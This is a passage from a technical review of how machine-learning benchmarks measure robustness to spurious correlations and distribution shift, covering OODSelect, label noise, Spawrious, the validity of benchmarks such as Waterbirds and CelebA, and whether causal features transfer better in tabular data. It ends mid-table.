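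### OODSelect

An average over a whole test environment may also hide a group of examples on which better models do worse. Salaudeen and colleagues search for such groups with a procedure they call OODSelect:

1. Train many models on the same training environments. Record each model's in-distribution accuracy and whether it classifies each test example correctly.
2. Divide the models at random, 60% for selecting examples, 20% for tuning the selection and 20% for the final check.
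3. Give each test example j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimise

corr(in-distribution accuracy, weighted test accuracy) + λ(N − Σⱼ sⱼ)²,

where N is the number of examples wanted and λ sets how strictly the procedure keeps to it.

4. Compute the correlation on the selected examples for the models kept back for the final check.

They repeat this for many values of N, and count a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal of the line. The table gives the largest subset they report for each test environment. For comparison, it gives the correlation on an equal number of the examples that models most often get wrong.

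| Test environment | Size of subset | Pearson, selected | Rank, selected | Pearson, most often wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 |
| CivilComments | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| VLCS | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.92 |
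| Terra Incognita | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 | −0.22 |
| PACS | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Smaller subsets often show a stronger reversal. For a subset of 10,000 chest X-rays, the Pearson correlation is −0.99, while random samples of the same size give 0.84.

Salaudeen and colleagues say that outliers do not drive their results, since rank correlations lead to the same conclusions. This holds for the chest X-rays and CivilComments, but not for PACS or hospital 5, where the rank correlation on the selected examples is positive. A minority of models with extreme accuracies probably produce the negative slope in those two cases.

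### Whether the selection creates the pattern

Choosing examples because better models fail on them could produce a negative correlation by chance alone. Held-out models guard well against this because they played no part in the selection. They could still resemble the models used for selection, so Salaudeen and colleagues also repeated the test with unrelated architectures. The reversal weakened but remained for chest X-rays, their clearest case. Separately selected subsets of different sizes also overlapped more than chance would explain.

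These checks make it likely that some real property of the examples causes better models to fail. They do not show that the property is a spurious feature. Wrong labels in the test data would have the same effect, because a better model more often gives the true answer and the benchmark counts it as an error. Consider a yes-or-no task with 1,000 test examples:

- 600 are so easy that every model gets them right.
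- 300 are harder, and a model gets a fraction a of them right.
- 100 are just as hard but have the wrong label, so the benchmark counts only a fraction 1 − a as right.

Let a be 0.7 for a weak model and 0.9 for a strong one, and let the strong model also be more accurate in-distribution.

| Examples | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 84% | 88% |
| The easy ones and the mislabelled ones (700) | 90% | 87% |
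| The 700 that models most often get wrong | 77% | 83% |

The strong model performs better overall but worse on a subset that makes up 70% of the data, even though no spurious feature is involved. The same reversal would appear in new models and architectures. Salaudeen and colleagues use a comparison with the most misclassified examples to rule out general difficulty, such as label noise, but that comparison would not reveal the problem either.

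The example also shows that the size of a subset can mislead. Only 100 of the 700 examples favour the weak model, and the 600 easy ones make the subset larger without changing the direction of the slope. In Jarvis (2026), *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the OODSelect researchers, says that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The correlations support this claim only for average accuracy over the subset, and do not show whether the model does worse on most of the patients in it, or by how much.

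One result is some evidence against wrong labels as the explanation. Salaudeen and colleagues also tested general vision-language models that had not trained on the benchmark's training environments. Among these, better models also did better on the selected examples, with correlations from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. If the labels were wrong, good models of any kind should have scored worse on those examples. This evidence is weak for the two-class medical tasks, because models not trained for a task may differ mainly in how often they choose the more common class, which would move both accuracies together. "No finding" applies to 38% of all the test X-rays and 39% of the selected ones, so favouring one class would affect accuracy on both sets about equally. Salaudeen and colleagues also warn against reading the result as evidence of robustness, because the models may have seen these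 public datasets before.

Descriptions of the selected examples give some clues. In Terra Incognita, the selected images include partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while those left out include bobcats centred in the frame in daylight. A category of pleural conditions appears in 68% of the selected chest X-rays and 61% of the full set, and the proportions by sex, race and presence of support devices also differ. These differences are statistically significant, but with 55,000 images even a small difference would be. Automatic descriptions were less useful. For VLCS, which consists of ordinary photos, a language model generated "x-ray or radiographic". A radiologist could test the label-error explanation directly by relabelling a sample of the selected X-rays.

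### Label noise can break the line

Errors in the training labels can also make the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negative. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained networks on a version of Colored MNIST until they fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, then tested them on correctly labelled images with a weaker link between colour and label. Networks with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to do better on these images when there was little label noise, but worse when there was more.

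Part of the reason may be specific to this task. Label noise makes shape a worse guide to the recorded label but doesn't affect colour in the same way, because the colours are based on the recorded label. In the original Colored MNIST, colour predicts the recorded label better than shape in training only because a quarter of the labels are flipped. Without the flips, a network that read the digits correctly would be right every time and would gain nothing from colour.

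Their experiment with satellite images separates the conditions better. They trained more than 400 networks on a dataset with an artificial correlation between the region of the world and the type of object in the image.

| Training labels | Training | Relation between the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Until the network fits every label | Positive |
| Noisy, with probability 0.5 | Until the network fits every label | Negative |
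| Noisy, with probability 0.5 | Stopped or restricted before it fits every label | Positive, but weaker than with correct labels |

The training data contained the spurious correlation in all three cases, but the line reversed in only one. The line's direction alone is therefore weak evidence of whether networks learned the correlation. Sanyal and colleagues also found evidence that noise without a spurious correlation was not enough to reverse the line on these two datasets.

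Their theorem shows that a model can fail in a new environment without any feature that was correlated with the label in training. To fit a wrong label, a network has to use some detail that sets that example apart, and most such details are nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task. Sanyal and colleagues consider a linear classifier that gives weight to k nuisance features. The sizes of these weights lie between τ and M. In the new environment, the nuisance features shift independently, with random variation of scale σ, and on average they push the score towards the wrong answer by γ per unit of weight. If no positive score exceeds B, and B is at most kτγ, the probability of misclassifying a given positively scored example is at least

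1 − exp(−k(τγ − B/k)² / (2σ²M²)).

When every weight is 0.1, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and B = 1, this lower bound is 12% for 25 nuisance features, 89% for 50 and 99.97% for 100. The bound rises because the features' small shifts add up, even though no single feature matters much. In simulations with noisy labels, more training data raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered accuracy in the new environment, because it also contained more wrong labels to memorise.

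The theorem assumes that the shift works against the classifier, which a random shift would do only some of the time. Even so, the "accuracy on the line" pattern can break down on a benchmark because its models have memorised noise. A method that prevents memorisation, such as early stopping, would score well on that benchmark without learning anything about causes.

### Spawrious

Researchers who build the correlations themselves can avoid much of this uncertainty. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) used a text-to-image model to generate *Spawrious*, a set of 152,064 realistic images of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. They used an image-captioning model to discard pictures that lacked the required content. Because they chose the background of every image, anyone can calculate the score of a classifier that uses only the background.

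In the easiest version, each breed has its own usual background, and a beach serves as a shared alternative.

| Breed | Usual background in training | Background in the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Desert | Dirt |
| Dachshund | Jungle | Snow |
| Labrador | Dirt | Desert |
| Corgi | Snow | Jungle |

Each breed's usual background appears in 97% of the images in one training environment and 87% in the other. A background-only classifier that guesses on beach images would score about 98% and 90%. In the test environment, every dog stands in front of another breed's usual background, so the same classifier would score 0%, far below any plausible threshold.

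Other versions link groups of breeds to groups of backgrounds. In one, bulldogs and dachshunds appear only on dirt or in the jungle during training, and labradors and corgis only in snow or on a beach. In the test environment, the two pairs of breeds swap backgrounds. The training backgrounds rule out two of the four breeds but do not distinguish between the other two. A classifier that narrowed the choice by background and then judged by the dog's appearance could reach perfect training accuracy and still misclassify every test image.

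An 18-layer network trained by ERM scored 72%, 70% and 66% on the three versions with one background per breed, and 73%, 51% and 47% on the three with groups. Over all six, ERM averaged 63.1% and IRM 60.6%, while CORAL and MMD-AAE, which match feature distributions across environments, averaged 70.8% and 71.9%. The versions with one background per breed favour matching methods because each breed is equally common in both training environments and only the mix of backgrounds differs. Matching the features therefore discourages the network from using background without making it worse at recognising breeds.

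Even on this benchmark, a network's error rate doesn't measure its reliance on background, since some breeds may be hard to tell apart. Lynch and colleagues found further signs in the networks' mistakes that they had used the background. Training a network on the same breeds with balanced backgrounds would show how much error remains when the background doesn't help predict the breed. Lynch and colleagues also set the difficulty levels by how badly ERM did, so the benchmark provides little evidence of how often ERM fails on data that nobody selected for this purpose.

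### A check to run before trusting a benchmark

An evaluator can combine these results in a check that needs one suspected feature, such as the chest drain, and a reasonably accurate label for it:

1. **Compute the threshold.** Measure how accurately the feature alone predicts the target in the training and test environments. Compare its test accuracy with that of a model that cannot use it.
2. **Train models that differ in their reliance on the feature.** Train some on the ordinary data, some on data resampled so that the feature is unrelated to the target, and some on data that strengthen the link. Keep the amount of data the same, and vary the architecture and length of training within each group.
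3. **Confirm that the reliance differs.** Edit the feature in or out of some images, or compare cases with and without it, and measure how much the predictions change.
4. **Plot the two accuracies on a probit scale.** Mark the three groups separately, and report the rank correlation as well as the Pearson correlation.
5. **Repeat the plot without memorisation.** Stop training early or correct a sample of the labels, and see whether the pattern remains.

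| Pattern | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|
| Models trained on balanced data do worse in-distribution and better in the test environment | The benchmark penalises this feature, and test accuracy is evidence about reliance on it |
| Models trained on balanced data do worse in both | The benchmark probably rewards this feature, and a high test score is no evidence against reliance on it |
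| All three groups lie on the same rising line | Test accuracy reveals nothing about this feature beyond what in-distribution accuracy already shows |
| The line falls only when models memorise noisy labels | Noise contributes to the fall, so the fall alone is not evidence of a causal test |
| The line rises overall but falls in one subgroup | Something in the subgroup penalises better models, and the evaluator should check its labels before blaming a shortcut |

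The comparison between groups matters more than the overall correlation, and it requires far fewer models. Salaudeen and colleagues needed about 610 models on Camelyon17 before adding another changed the correlation by less than 1%. A few runs each of balanced and ordinary training can be enough to show a difference of several points between them. If resampling leaves too few examples, as it might when almost every treated patient has a drain, edited images can replace the resampled ones.

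A benchmark that passes this check for chest drains may still reward models for relying on the scanner or the patient's age. An evaluator with no feature in mind can reasonably look for one in the examples that OODSelect picks out, once someone has checked their labels.

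## Checking that benchmarks agree with one another

An evaluator with no particular feature in mind can check a benchmark by comparing its ranking of training methods with those of other benchmarks. If two benchmarks both measure resistance to spurious correlations, a method that does well on one should do well on the other, but in published results it often does not.

### Construct validity and convergent validity

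Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. Suppose a school tests arithmetic using only word problems, so marks depend partly on reading. To find out how much, the school can give the same pupils a page of plain sums and a reading test. The word problems have convergent validity if they rank pupils much as the sums do, and discriminant validity if they agree less with the reading test than with the sums. If they agree more with the reading test, they mainly measure reading.

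In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks. They found that BBQ-accuracy, a score meant to measure social bias, ranks models more like reasoning benchmarks do than like other bias benchmarks do. Checks of this kind are uncommon. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that many lacked an agreed definition of what they measured, and that few papers used statistical tests.

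### Waterbirds and CelebA

Two image datasets dominate research on spurious correlations. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) describes Waterbirds as combining photos of birds with separate photos of backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. CelebA contains photos of faces, and the task is to recognise blond hair, with gender as the spurious attribute. Each combination of label and attribute defines a group. The training counts come from *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025).

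| Waterbirds group | Images | CelebA group | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | Woman, not blond | 71,629 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | Man, not blond | 66,874 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | Woman, blond | 22,880 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | Man, blond | 1,387 |

A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of the Waterbirds training images but only 50% of the test images, where each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. Waterbirds therefore penalises reliance on background. Gender is less useful for predicting blond hair in CelebA, since only 24% of the women are blond. But only 2% of the men are, so a network is more accurate if it needs stronger evidence to classify a man as blond.

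Waterbirds and CelebA both rank methods by worst-group accuracy. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that ordinary training has an average accuracy of 84.1% on Waterbirds and a worst-group accuracy of 69.1%. On CelebA, the figures are 95.1% and 62.6%. CelebA's test set has 180 blond men. If they are the worst group and a method classifies 90% of them correctly, the standard error is 2.2 points, which is larger than the 1.4-point spread among the four best methods.

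### How far the rankings disagree

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) examined 22 methods in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, starting from scores that Yang and colleagues had published. Results on Waterbirds and CelebA agreed only mildly. Results for DFR differed sharply between Waterbirds and NICO++, where the attribute is the object's surroundings. DFR trains a network in the ordinary way, then refits only the classifier on data balanced across groups. It was the best method on Waterbirds, with 91.0% worst-group accuracy, but the second worst on NICO++, with 23.7%.

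The contrast depends heavily on DFR. Across the 19 methods with published scores on both benchmarks, the correlation is about −0.15, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few methods. Without DFR, it is about +0.18.

The contrast also depends on whether the methods are given group labels. When Yang and colleagues withheld them, so that methods could balance only the classes, DFR was the best on both benchmarks, with 89.0% and 38.0%. NICO++ has 60 classes in six contexts, or 360 possible groups, and at least one group has no training images. Balancing so many groups probably left DFR with too little data to refit the classifier.

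Chance is another likely source of disagreement. On NICO++, four methods scored exactly 40.0% in every run, which suggests that the worst group contains only a handful of test images. *STRABLE* (2026) proves that two benchmarks drawn independently from the same source can rank models differently. This disagreement shrinks as the benchmarks grow, at a rate set by the two models that are hardest to tell apart. *BenchBrowser* (2026) allows for chance by measuring how well rankings agree when both come from samples of the same reference set, so that only agreement below that level counts against a benchmark.

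### Three requirements

Bell and colleagues propose that a benchmark for spurious correlations should meet three requirements:

1. **Ordinary training fails on some groups.** They measure the spread (standard deviation) of an ordinarily trained network's accuracy across groups.
2. **Methods receive different scores.** They measure the spread of worst-group accuracy across methods.
3. **Similar benchmarks rank methods alike.** They check whether a benchmark agrees most with those that resemble it.

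The third requirement needs a measure of resemblance. Bell and colleagues use the difficulty that the spurious correlation adds to the task, which they call K:

K = log [ P(labels of the worst group ∣ images, reweighted model) / P(labels of the worst group ∣ images, ordinary model) ]

Both probabilities are for test images. The reweighted model is the same network, trained with each example weighted in inverse proportion to the size of its group. In Waterbirds, a waterbird on land counts about 62 times as much as a landbird on land, so errors from relying on the background add much more to the training loss. A high K means that discouraging this shortcut helps the worst group a great deal.

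K combines three factors, which Bell and colleagues tested by altering the datasets. K rose when they strengthened the link between attribute and label. In Waterbirds, it fell when they added noise to the backgrounds, which makes the attribute harder to learn, and rose when they added noise to the birds, which makes the intended task harder. Mutual information, a common measure of how strongly two variables are related, captures only the link between attribute and label. It would stay the same if the Waterbirds backgrounds were replaced with pure noise, although no network could then exploit them.

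The choice of reweighting method has little effect on K. Bell and colleagues recomputed K with GroupDRO, which minimises the loss of the worst-performing group, and the new values had a correlation of 0.97 with the original ones.

To test the third requirement, they correlate one benchmark's scores for all the methods with the scores from each of the other benchmarks. They then plot these correlations against the difference in K. For a valid benchmark, the correlation should fall as the difference grows, and they use how steeply it falls as their measure of convergent validity.

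### Which benchmarks fail

Bell and colleagues applied the tests to existing benchmarks and to two of their own. Citybirds is a version of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds. Animals vs. Plants is a control in which the attribute is whether a photo comes from Asia or Europe. A linear classifier on pretrained features could not predict the region better than chance, so the attribute offers no practical shortcut.

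| Benchmark | Label; attribute | K | Spread across groups (points) | Requirements failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond hair; gender | 2.39 | 23.6 | None |
| CheXpert | Any X-ray finding; race and gender | 1.35 | 31.5 | None |
| Waterbirds | Bird type; land or water | 1.32 | 12.7 | None |
| Citybirds | Bird type; urban or rural | 1.32 | 15.6 | None |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment; group mentioned | 1.00 | 19.4 | None |
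| Colored MNIST | Digit; colour | 0.80 | 35.7 | None |
| Animals vs. Plants | Animal or plant; continent | 0.22 | 6.5 | Third |
| MetaShift | Cat or dog; indoors or outdoors | 0.18 | 9.8 | None |
| ImageNetBG | Nine kinds of object; none recorded | −0.01 | 0.7 | All three |
| MultiNLI | Relation between two sentences; negation | −0.15 | 10.8 | Third |
| NICO++ | 60 kinds of object; surroundings | −0.47 | 11.1 | None |

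K's size suggests that it is an average per image in natural logarithms. If so, the reweighted network typically assigns the correct label about 11 times as much probability as the ordinary network does in CelebA's worst group, and about 4 times as much in Waterbirds' worst group. Reweighting makes no difference in ImageNetBG, and it makes the correct labels less probable in the worst group of NICO++.

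ImageNetBG clearly fails, but the failure is hard to interpret because the dataset has no attribute labels, so its "groups" are simply the nine classes. A network could fail badly on unusual backgrounds without performing very differently across classes.

The verdict on MultiNLI is less well supported. Bell and colleagues say that K values from their image network and their language network are not comparable. Only one other benchmark in the table, CivilComments, uses text, so the slope for MultiNLI must depend on comparisons with image benchmarks. In Yang and colleagues' results, GroupDRO also raises worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI from 66.8% to 76.0%, a large gain for a task that supposedly has little to do with shortcuts. K can fail to reflect such gains because it uses probabilities rather than accuracy, and a few confident mistakes can outweigh many correct answers.

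Passing all three requirements does not show that a benchmark measures resistance to spurious correlations. MetaShift passes although its K is slightly below that of the control, and NICO++ passes with the lowest K of all. Bell and colleagues took eight benchmarks from Yang and colleagues for the main analysis. Yang and colleagues use group sizes to classify each dataset's main difficulty, and they class only three of the eight, Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift, as containing spurious correlations. They attribute the difficulty of NICO++ to rare or missing combinations of object and surroundings. If Yang and colleagues are right, NICO++ and Waterbirds test different abilities, so their disagreement is not surprising.

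Researchers still use the rejected benchmarks. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) lists MultiNLI among the widely used tests of robustness to spurious correlations, and *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) uses it alongside Waterbirds and CelebA. Bell and colleagues criticise this use of MultiNLI, whose designers built it for another purpose. They also argue that researchers should not benchmark on CelebA, despite its high K, because its binary gender labels come from annotators' perceptions and could reinforce harmful views.

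### Why averaging misleads

When benchmarks conflict, researchers usually average the scores. DFR averages 57% across Waterbirds and NICO++, while CRT, another method that retrains the classifier, averages 62%. But DFR scores 11 points higher than CRT on Waterbirds, so someone whose problem resembles Waterbirds should prefer DFR.

Benchmarks also influence the average more when methods' scores on them vary widely. ImageNetBG is the least valid benchmark in the table, but it distorts the average little because methods' scores on it have a standard deviation of only 2.2 points, compared with 10.9 for MultiNLI. GroupDRO is the best method on both MultiNLI and the control, and has the highest average over all the benchmarks. When Bell and colleagues average only over the valid benchmarks, the best method is ReSample, which draws training examples equally from every group.

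### Agreement from a shared flaw

Two benchmarks can also agree because they share something they aren't meant to test. Two arithmetic tests made of word problems, for example, would agree closely because both depend on reading. Waterbirds and Citybirds have the highest convergent validity in the analysis, 0.41 each, but they were built the same way, with the same bird task and group sizes. A method that exploited the visible edges of pasted birds would do well on both. The two also have the same K, so the distance between them is zero, and high agreement at zero distance makes the slope steeper for each.

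All the image benchmarks in the analysis also use the same kind of network with the same ImageNet pretraining, and pretraining has a large effect. Yang and colleagues found that an ordinarily trained vision transformer had a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 51.2% after pretraining on ImageNet and 82.7% after pretraining on a larger collection called SWAG. That 31.5-point difference is larger than the 22-point difference between ordinary training and DFR.

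Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same task structure or scoring format sometimes agreed more than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept. They also point out that a comparison benchmark may be invalid, so they compare each benchmark with a whole set and check that benchmarks of different concepts agree less than those of the same concept. For spurious correlations, a stronger test would therefore use benchmarks that share an intended property but little else, such as ones built from images of birds pasted onto backgrounds, unedited X-rays and text, along with a control for general image recognition.

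### Choosing the most similar benchmark

Bell and colleagues also suggest that someone with a new dataset compute its K, find the valid benchmark with the closest K, and use the method that does best on that benchmark. They tested this by treating each benchmark in turn as the new dataset, and added Dollar Street, a collection of photos of household objects from different regions of the world. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the method each strategy selects.

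| New problem | Best average, all benchmarks | Best average, valid benchmarks | Closest benchmark | Best method there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.2% | 85.4% | CheXpert | 87.4% |
| CheXpert | 71.8% | 74.2% | Citybirds | 74.0% |
| Citybirds | 89.5% | 88.2% | Waterbirds | 88.5% |
| Colored MNIST | 70.8% | 71.0% | Waterbirds | 71.1% |
| MetaShift | 75.9% | 80.0% | Colored MNIST | 72.3% |
| NICO++ | 33.3% | 35.6% | MetaShift | 35.6% |
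| Waterbirds | 84.8% | 85.6% | Citybirds | 86.7% |
| Dollar Street | 58.7% | 58.8% | NICO++ | 59.3% |
| **Mean** | 71.5% | 72.3% | | 71.8% |

Bell and colleagues count the recipe as successful in five of eight cases, but one of these is a tie and the other four are wins by 0.1 to 1.1 points. On MetaShift, the recipe does 7.7 points worse than averaging over the valid benchmarks, which makes it worse overall. The recipe always picks the closest benchmark, even when none is close, so it matches MetaShift, with a K of 0.18, to Colored MNIST, with a K of 0.80. There is better support for leaving out the invalid benchmarks before averaging, which helped on six of nine datasets, though by less than a point on average.

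Computing K also requires group labels. Anyone who has them can try the methods on their own data and compare worst-group accuracy directly, so the recipe mainly saves computing time. Yang and colleagues found that worst-class accuracy is a workable substitute for group labels in deciding when to stop training. On six datasets, choosing the point with the highest worst-class accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points compared with choosing on the test data, while choosing by overall accuracy lowered it by 15.0 points.

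### What a high rank implies about the representation

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, distinguish two inferences that researchers often draw together from a benchmark score. The first, extrapolation, is that a model will perform similarly on other benchmarks, and agreement between benchmarks supports it. The second, conceptualisation, is that the score reflects the property of interest, and it needs an argument that the benchmark's task, data and metric represent that property. In their ImageNet case study, model rankings carry over well to other image collections but accuracies fall, which supports extrapolation only for rankings.

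It is difficult to infer from results on Waterbirds or CelebA that a network has learned causal structure, because each benchmark tests resistance to only one labelled attribute. A network that ignores the background in Waterbirds may still rely on the outline left where the bird was pasted onto it.

A high score also does not require a better representation. Yang and colleagues trained the representation and the classifier separately, and balanced the data for one or the other. On datasets with spurious correlations, balancing the data for the classifier raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points, while balancing it for the representation lowered it by 0.3 points. DFR likewise reaches 91.0% on Waterbirds by changing only the classifier and keeping the features from ordinary training.

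## Whether causal features transfer better in real data

Inferring that a model relies on causes of the target because it predicts well in new environments assumes that causal features transfer better than other features. Surveys and hospital records are better suited than images to testing this assumption because they have named columns. Researchers can sort the columns by their causal relation to the target, train models on each group and compare the results.

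### Sixteen prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, did this for 16 classification tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Most came from TableShift, a benchmark of tabular data with several environments per task. After consulting published research, government sources and a medical practitioner, they sorted the features of each task:

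- **Causal:** the feature almost certainly affects the target, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for.
- **Arguably causal:** all the causal features, plus those that affect the target but may also be affected by it, and those that plausibly affect it.
- **Anti-causal:** the target almost certainly affects the feature, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for.

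One task is to predict whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes, with racial groups as the environments. The causal features are education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity, diet and exercise are only arguably causal. They affect the risk of diabetes, but a diagnosis also gives people a reason to change their habits, and insulin treatment can cause weight gain. High blood pressure, high cholesterol and heart disease are anti-causal. So is health insurance, because the cost of treatment encourages people to get insured.

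| Task | Environments | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Racial groups | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| High or low income | Regions of the US | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | Levels of education | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Voting in a presidential election | Regions of the US | 54 | 36 | 8 | none |

For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained gradient-boosted trees (which combine many small decision trees), several kinds of neural network, and methods designed for robustness or domain generalisation. They tried 50 hyperparameter settings per method and chose among them by accuracy on validation data from the training environments. They trained 42,000 models for the main results.

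In all 16 tasks, models using all the features had the highest accuracy, within error bars, both in distribution and out of distribution. The arguably causal features did at least as well as the causal ones in every task. Nastl and Hardt also found that accuracy fell significantly more between the training and test environments with the causal features than with all features in seven tasks. The causal features had a clear advantage on this measure only in predicting hospital deaths, where the model simply predicted the more common outcome.

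These results are weaker evidence against causal features than they appear, because the causal sets are small. For hospital deaths, the set has 5 of 7,491 features. For income, it has age, gender, race and place of birth, but not education or occupation. In seven tasks, the causal models often did little more than predict the more common label. Such a model's accuracy falls whenever that label becomes less common, whether or not the causal relations change.

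The theory of invariance concerns the complete set of direct causes, and the arguably causal features come closer to covering that set. In 15 of the 16 tasks, the drop in accuracy with these features was indistinguishable from the drop with all features. The study therefore gives good evidence that adding non-causal features did no harm in these data, but less evidence that causal features transfer badly. Comparing causal and non-causal sets with equal in-distribution accuracy would separate the effect of causality from the effect of having more information.

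### Further checks

Nastl and Hardt labelled some features as anti-causal in five tasks. Alone, these features predicted no better than a constant guess in distribution, and in two tasks they did extremely badly out of distribution. Yet adding them to the causal features improved out-of-distribution accuracy in all five tasks, so features that are useless or harmful alone can still help in combination with others.

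Mistakes in sorting the features are unlikely to explain the main result. Nastl and Hardt removed one causal feature at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of features per task. Subsets clearly beat the full set in only one task, predicting whether a pupil would answer a question correctly. Every subset that did better lacked the feature recording which skill the question tested, such as rounding, even though the skill plainly affects whether the pupil answers correctly. Nastl and Hardt have no explanation, but a real effect can differ between environments, for instance if one school teaches rounding well and another does not.

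Methods that look for causal structure automatically did not help either. In the eight tasks with enough training environments for invariant risk minimisation and similar methods, none of these methods beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction identified a cause in only one of the six tasks for which Nastl and Hardt report its results. The PC algorithm, which infers causal graphs from patterns of statistical independence, classified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment. Nastl and Hardt reasonably regard weeks worked as an effect.

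### What the theory promises

Nastl and Hardt write that their findings "don't contradict the theory". According to the theory, a predictor based on the direct causes has the lowest possible worst-case error, provided that the data include all the direct causes and the environments change only the features, not the mechanism that produces the target. The worst case covers arbitrarily large changes to the features. When the change is mild, a predictor that also uses non-causal features can do much better. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, the causal features gave better predictions only after a strong shift.

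They doubt that real tabular data of this kind meets the assumptions, and argue that supporters of causal methods should now provide real benchmarks where the methods succeed. They mention predicting hospital deaths before and after a change in the clinical information system as one candidate. Such a change can alter how staff record a patient's condition without changing the condition itself, so it could break non-causal correlations while leaving the causal ones intact.

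Nastl and Hardt also suggest a reason why using every feature might work. If the environments contain the same kinds of cases in different proportions, the best classifier in one is also the best in the others. This is true if the environments differ only in how common each combination of features is, such as when one state has more old people than another. It can fail if outcome rates also differ among people with the same features, because their more likely outcome may then change.

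### Unstable causes and stable non-causes

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* by examining Nastl and Hardt's own plots of how much each feature's relation to the target changes between environments. They chose income, voting and public health insurance, three tasks in which the causal features did especially badly. Several features that Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal were among the least stable, including race and place of birth for income, and age for public insurance. For many features without a causal label, the relation changed little or not at all. A model that used every feature could therefore draw on stable predictors that the causal model lacked.

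Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels are wrong or hidden confounders are present, but there are at least two other explanations. The effect may vary, for example if race affects income through discrimination that is worse in some regions than in others. Nastl and Hardt give a similar example from education, where smaller classes improved results much more in Tennessee than in California. The plots may also understate the stability of real causes if they show each feature alone, because invariance applies only to the complete set of direct causes.

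The reply makes a good case that these tasks do not test the theory, since the theory predicts an advantage for causes only when their relation to the target is stable and the other features' relation to it is not. This condition also means that an evaluator cannot assume causes will have an advantage in ordinary tabular data.

### How unstable a non-causal feature must be

Machlanski and colleagues illustrate the point with a simulation, and a simplified version is easy to solve exactly. Let

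y = x + s·r + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r is a non-causal feature, and x, r and the noise are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The number s is 1 in training and may differ in the test environment. The equation describes how r helps to predict y, not how y comes about, since otherwise r would be a cause too.

A linear model trained on both features learns to predict x + r. In the test environment, its error is (s − 1)·r + noise, so its mean squared error is 1 + (1 − s)². A model trained on the cause alone predicts x and has a mean squared error of 1 + s². The two mean squared errors are equal when s = 0.5, and the model trained on the cause alone does better only when s is below 0.5.

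| s in the test environment | Error with both features | Error with the cause alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| −1 (reversal) | 5.00 | 2.00 |

The non-causal feature can lose almost half its strength and still be worth using. Machlanski and colleagues add that a noisy measurement of a cause may predict less well than a clean measurement of something else.

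Weak shifts of this kind cannot explain all of Nastl and Hardt's results. In the table, the cause-only model's error never rises above its training value of 2, while the other model's error rises with every change in s. If unstable non-causal features were the only problem, the causal models would have lost less accuracy than the others, even where they were less accurate overall, but in seven tasks they lost significantly more. Models that mostly predict the common label may account for some of this, but a hidden confounder could produce the same pattern.

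### When a hidden confounder shifts

In *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, Prashant, Khatami and colleagues (2025) consider a hidden variable Z that affects both the features X and the target Y. They write P(Y | X) as the average of P(Y | X, Z), weighted by how likely each value of Z is given X. When the distribution of Z changes, the weights change too, so even a true cause can fail an invariance test.

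Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, argue that hidden confounding explains why non-causal features help in tabular benchmarks. When the task is to predict who receives food stamps, for example, the hidden variable may be a state's economic policies, which can affect both household income and who gets the benefit. Columns that carry information about those policies can partly stand in for them, even if the columns have no effect on who gets the benefit.

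A small linear model shows how much they can help. Let U be the hidden confounder, X a direct cause of Y, and W₁, …, Wₖ effects of U that have no influence on Y:

X = U + noise
Y = X + U + noise
Wᵢ = U + noise

U and all the noise terms are independent with variance 1. U has mean 0 in training and mean t in the test environment. The best training predictor based on X and the k proxies then has a test error of

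1 + 1/(k + 2) + t²/(k + 2)².

| Features | Error with no shift (t = 0) | Error after a shift (t = 3) |
|---|---|---|
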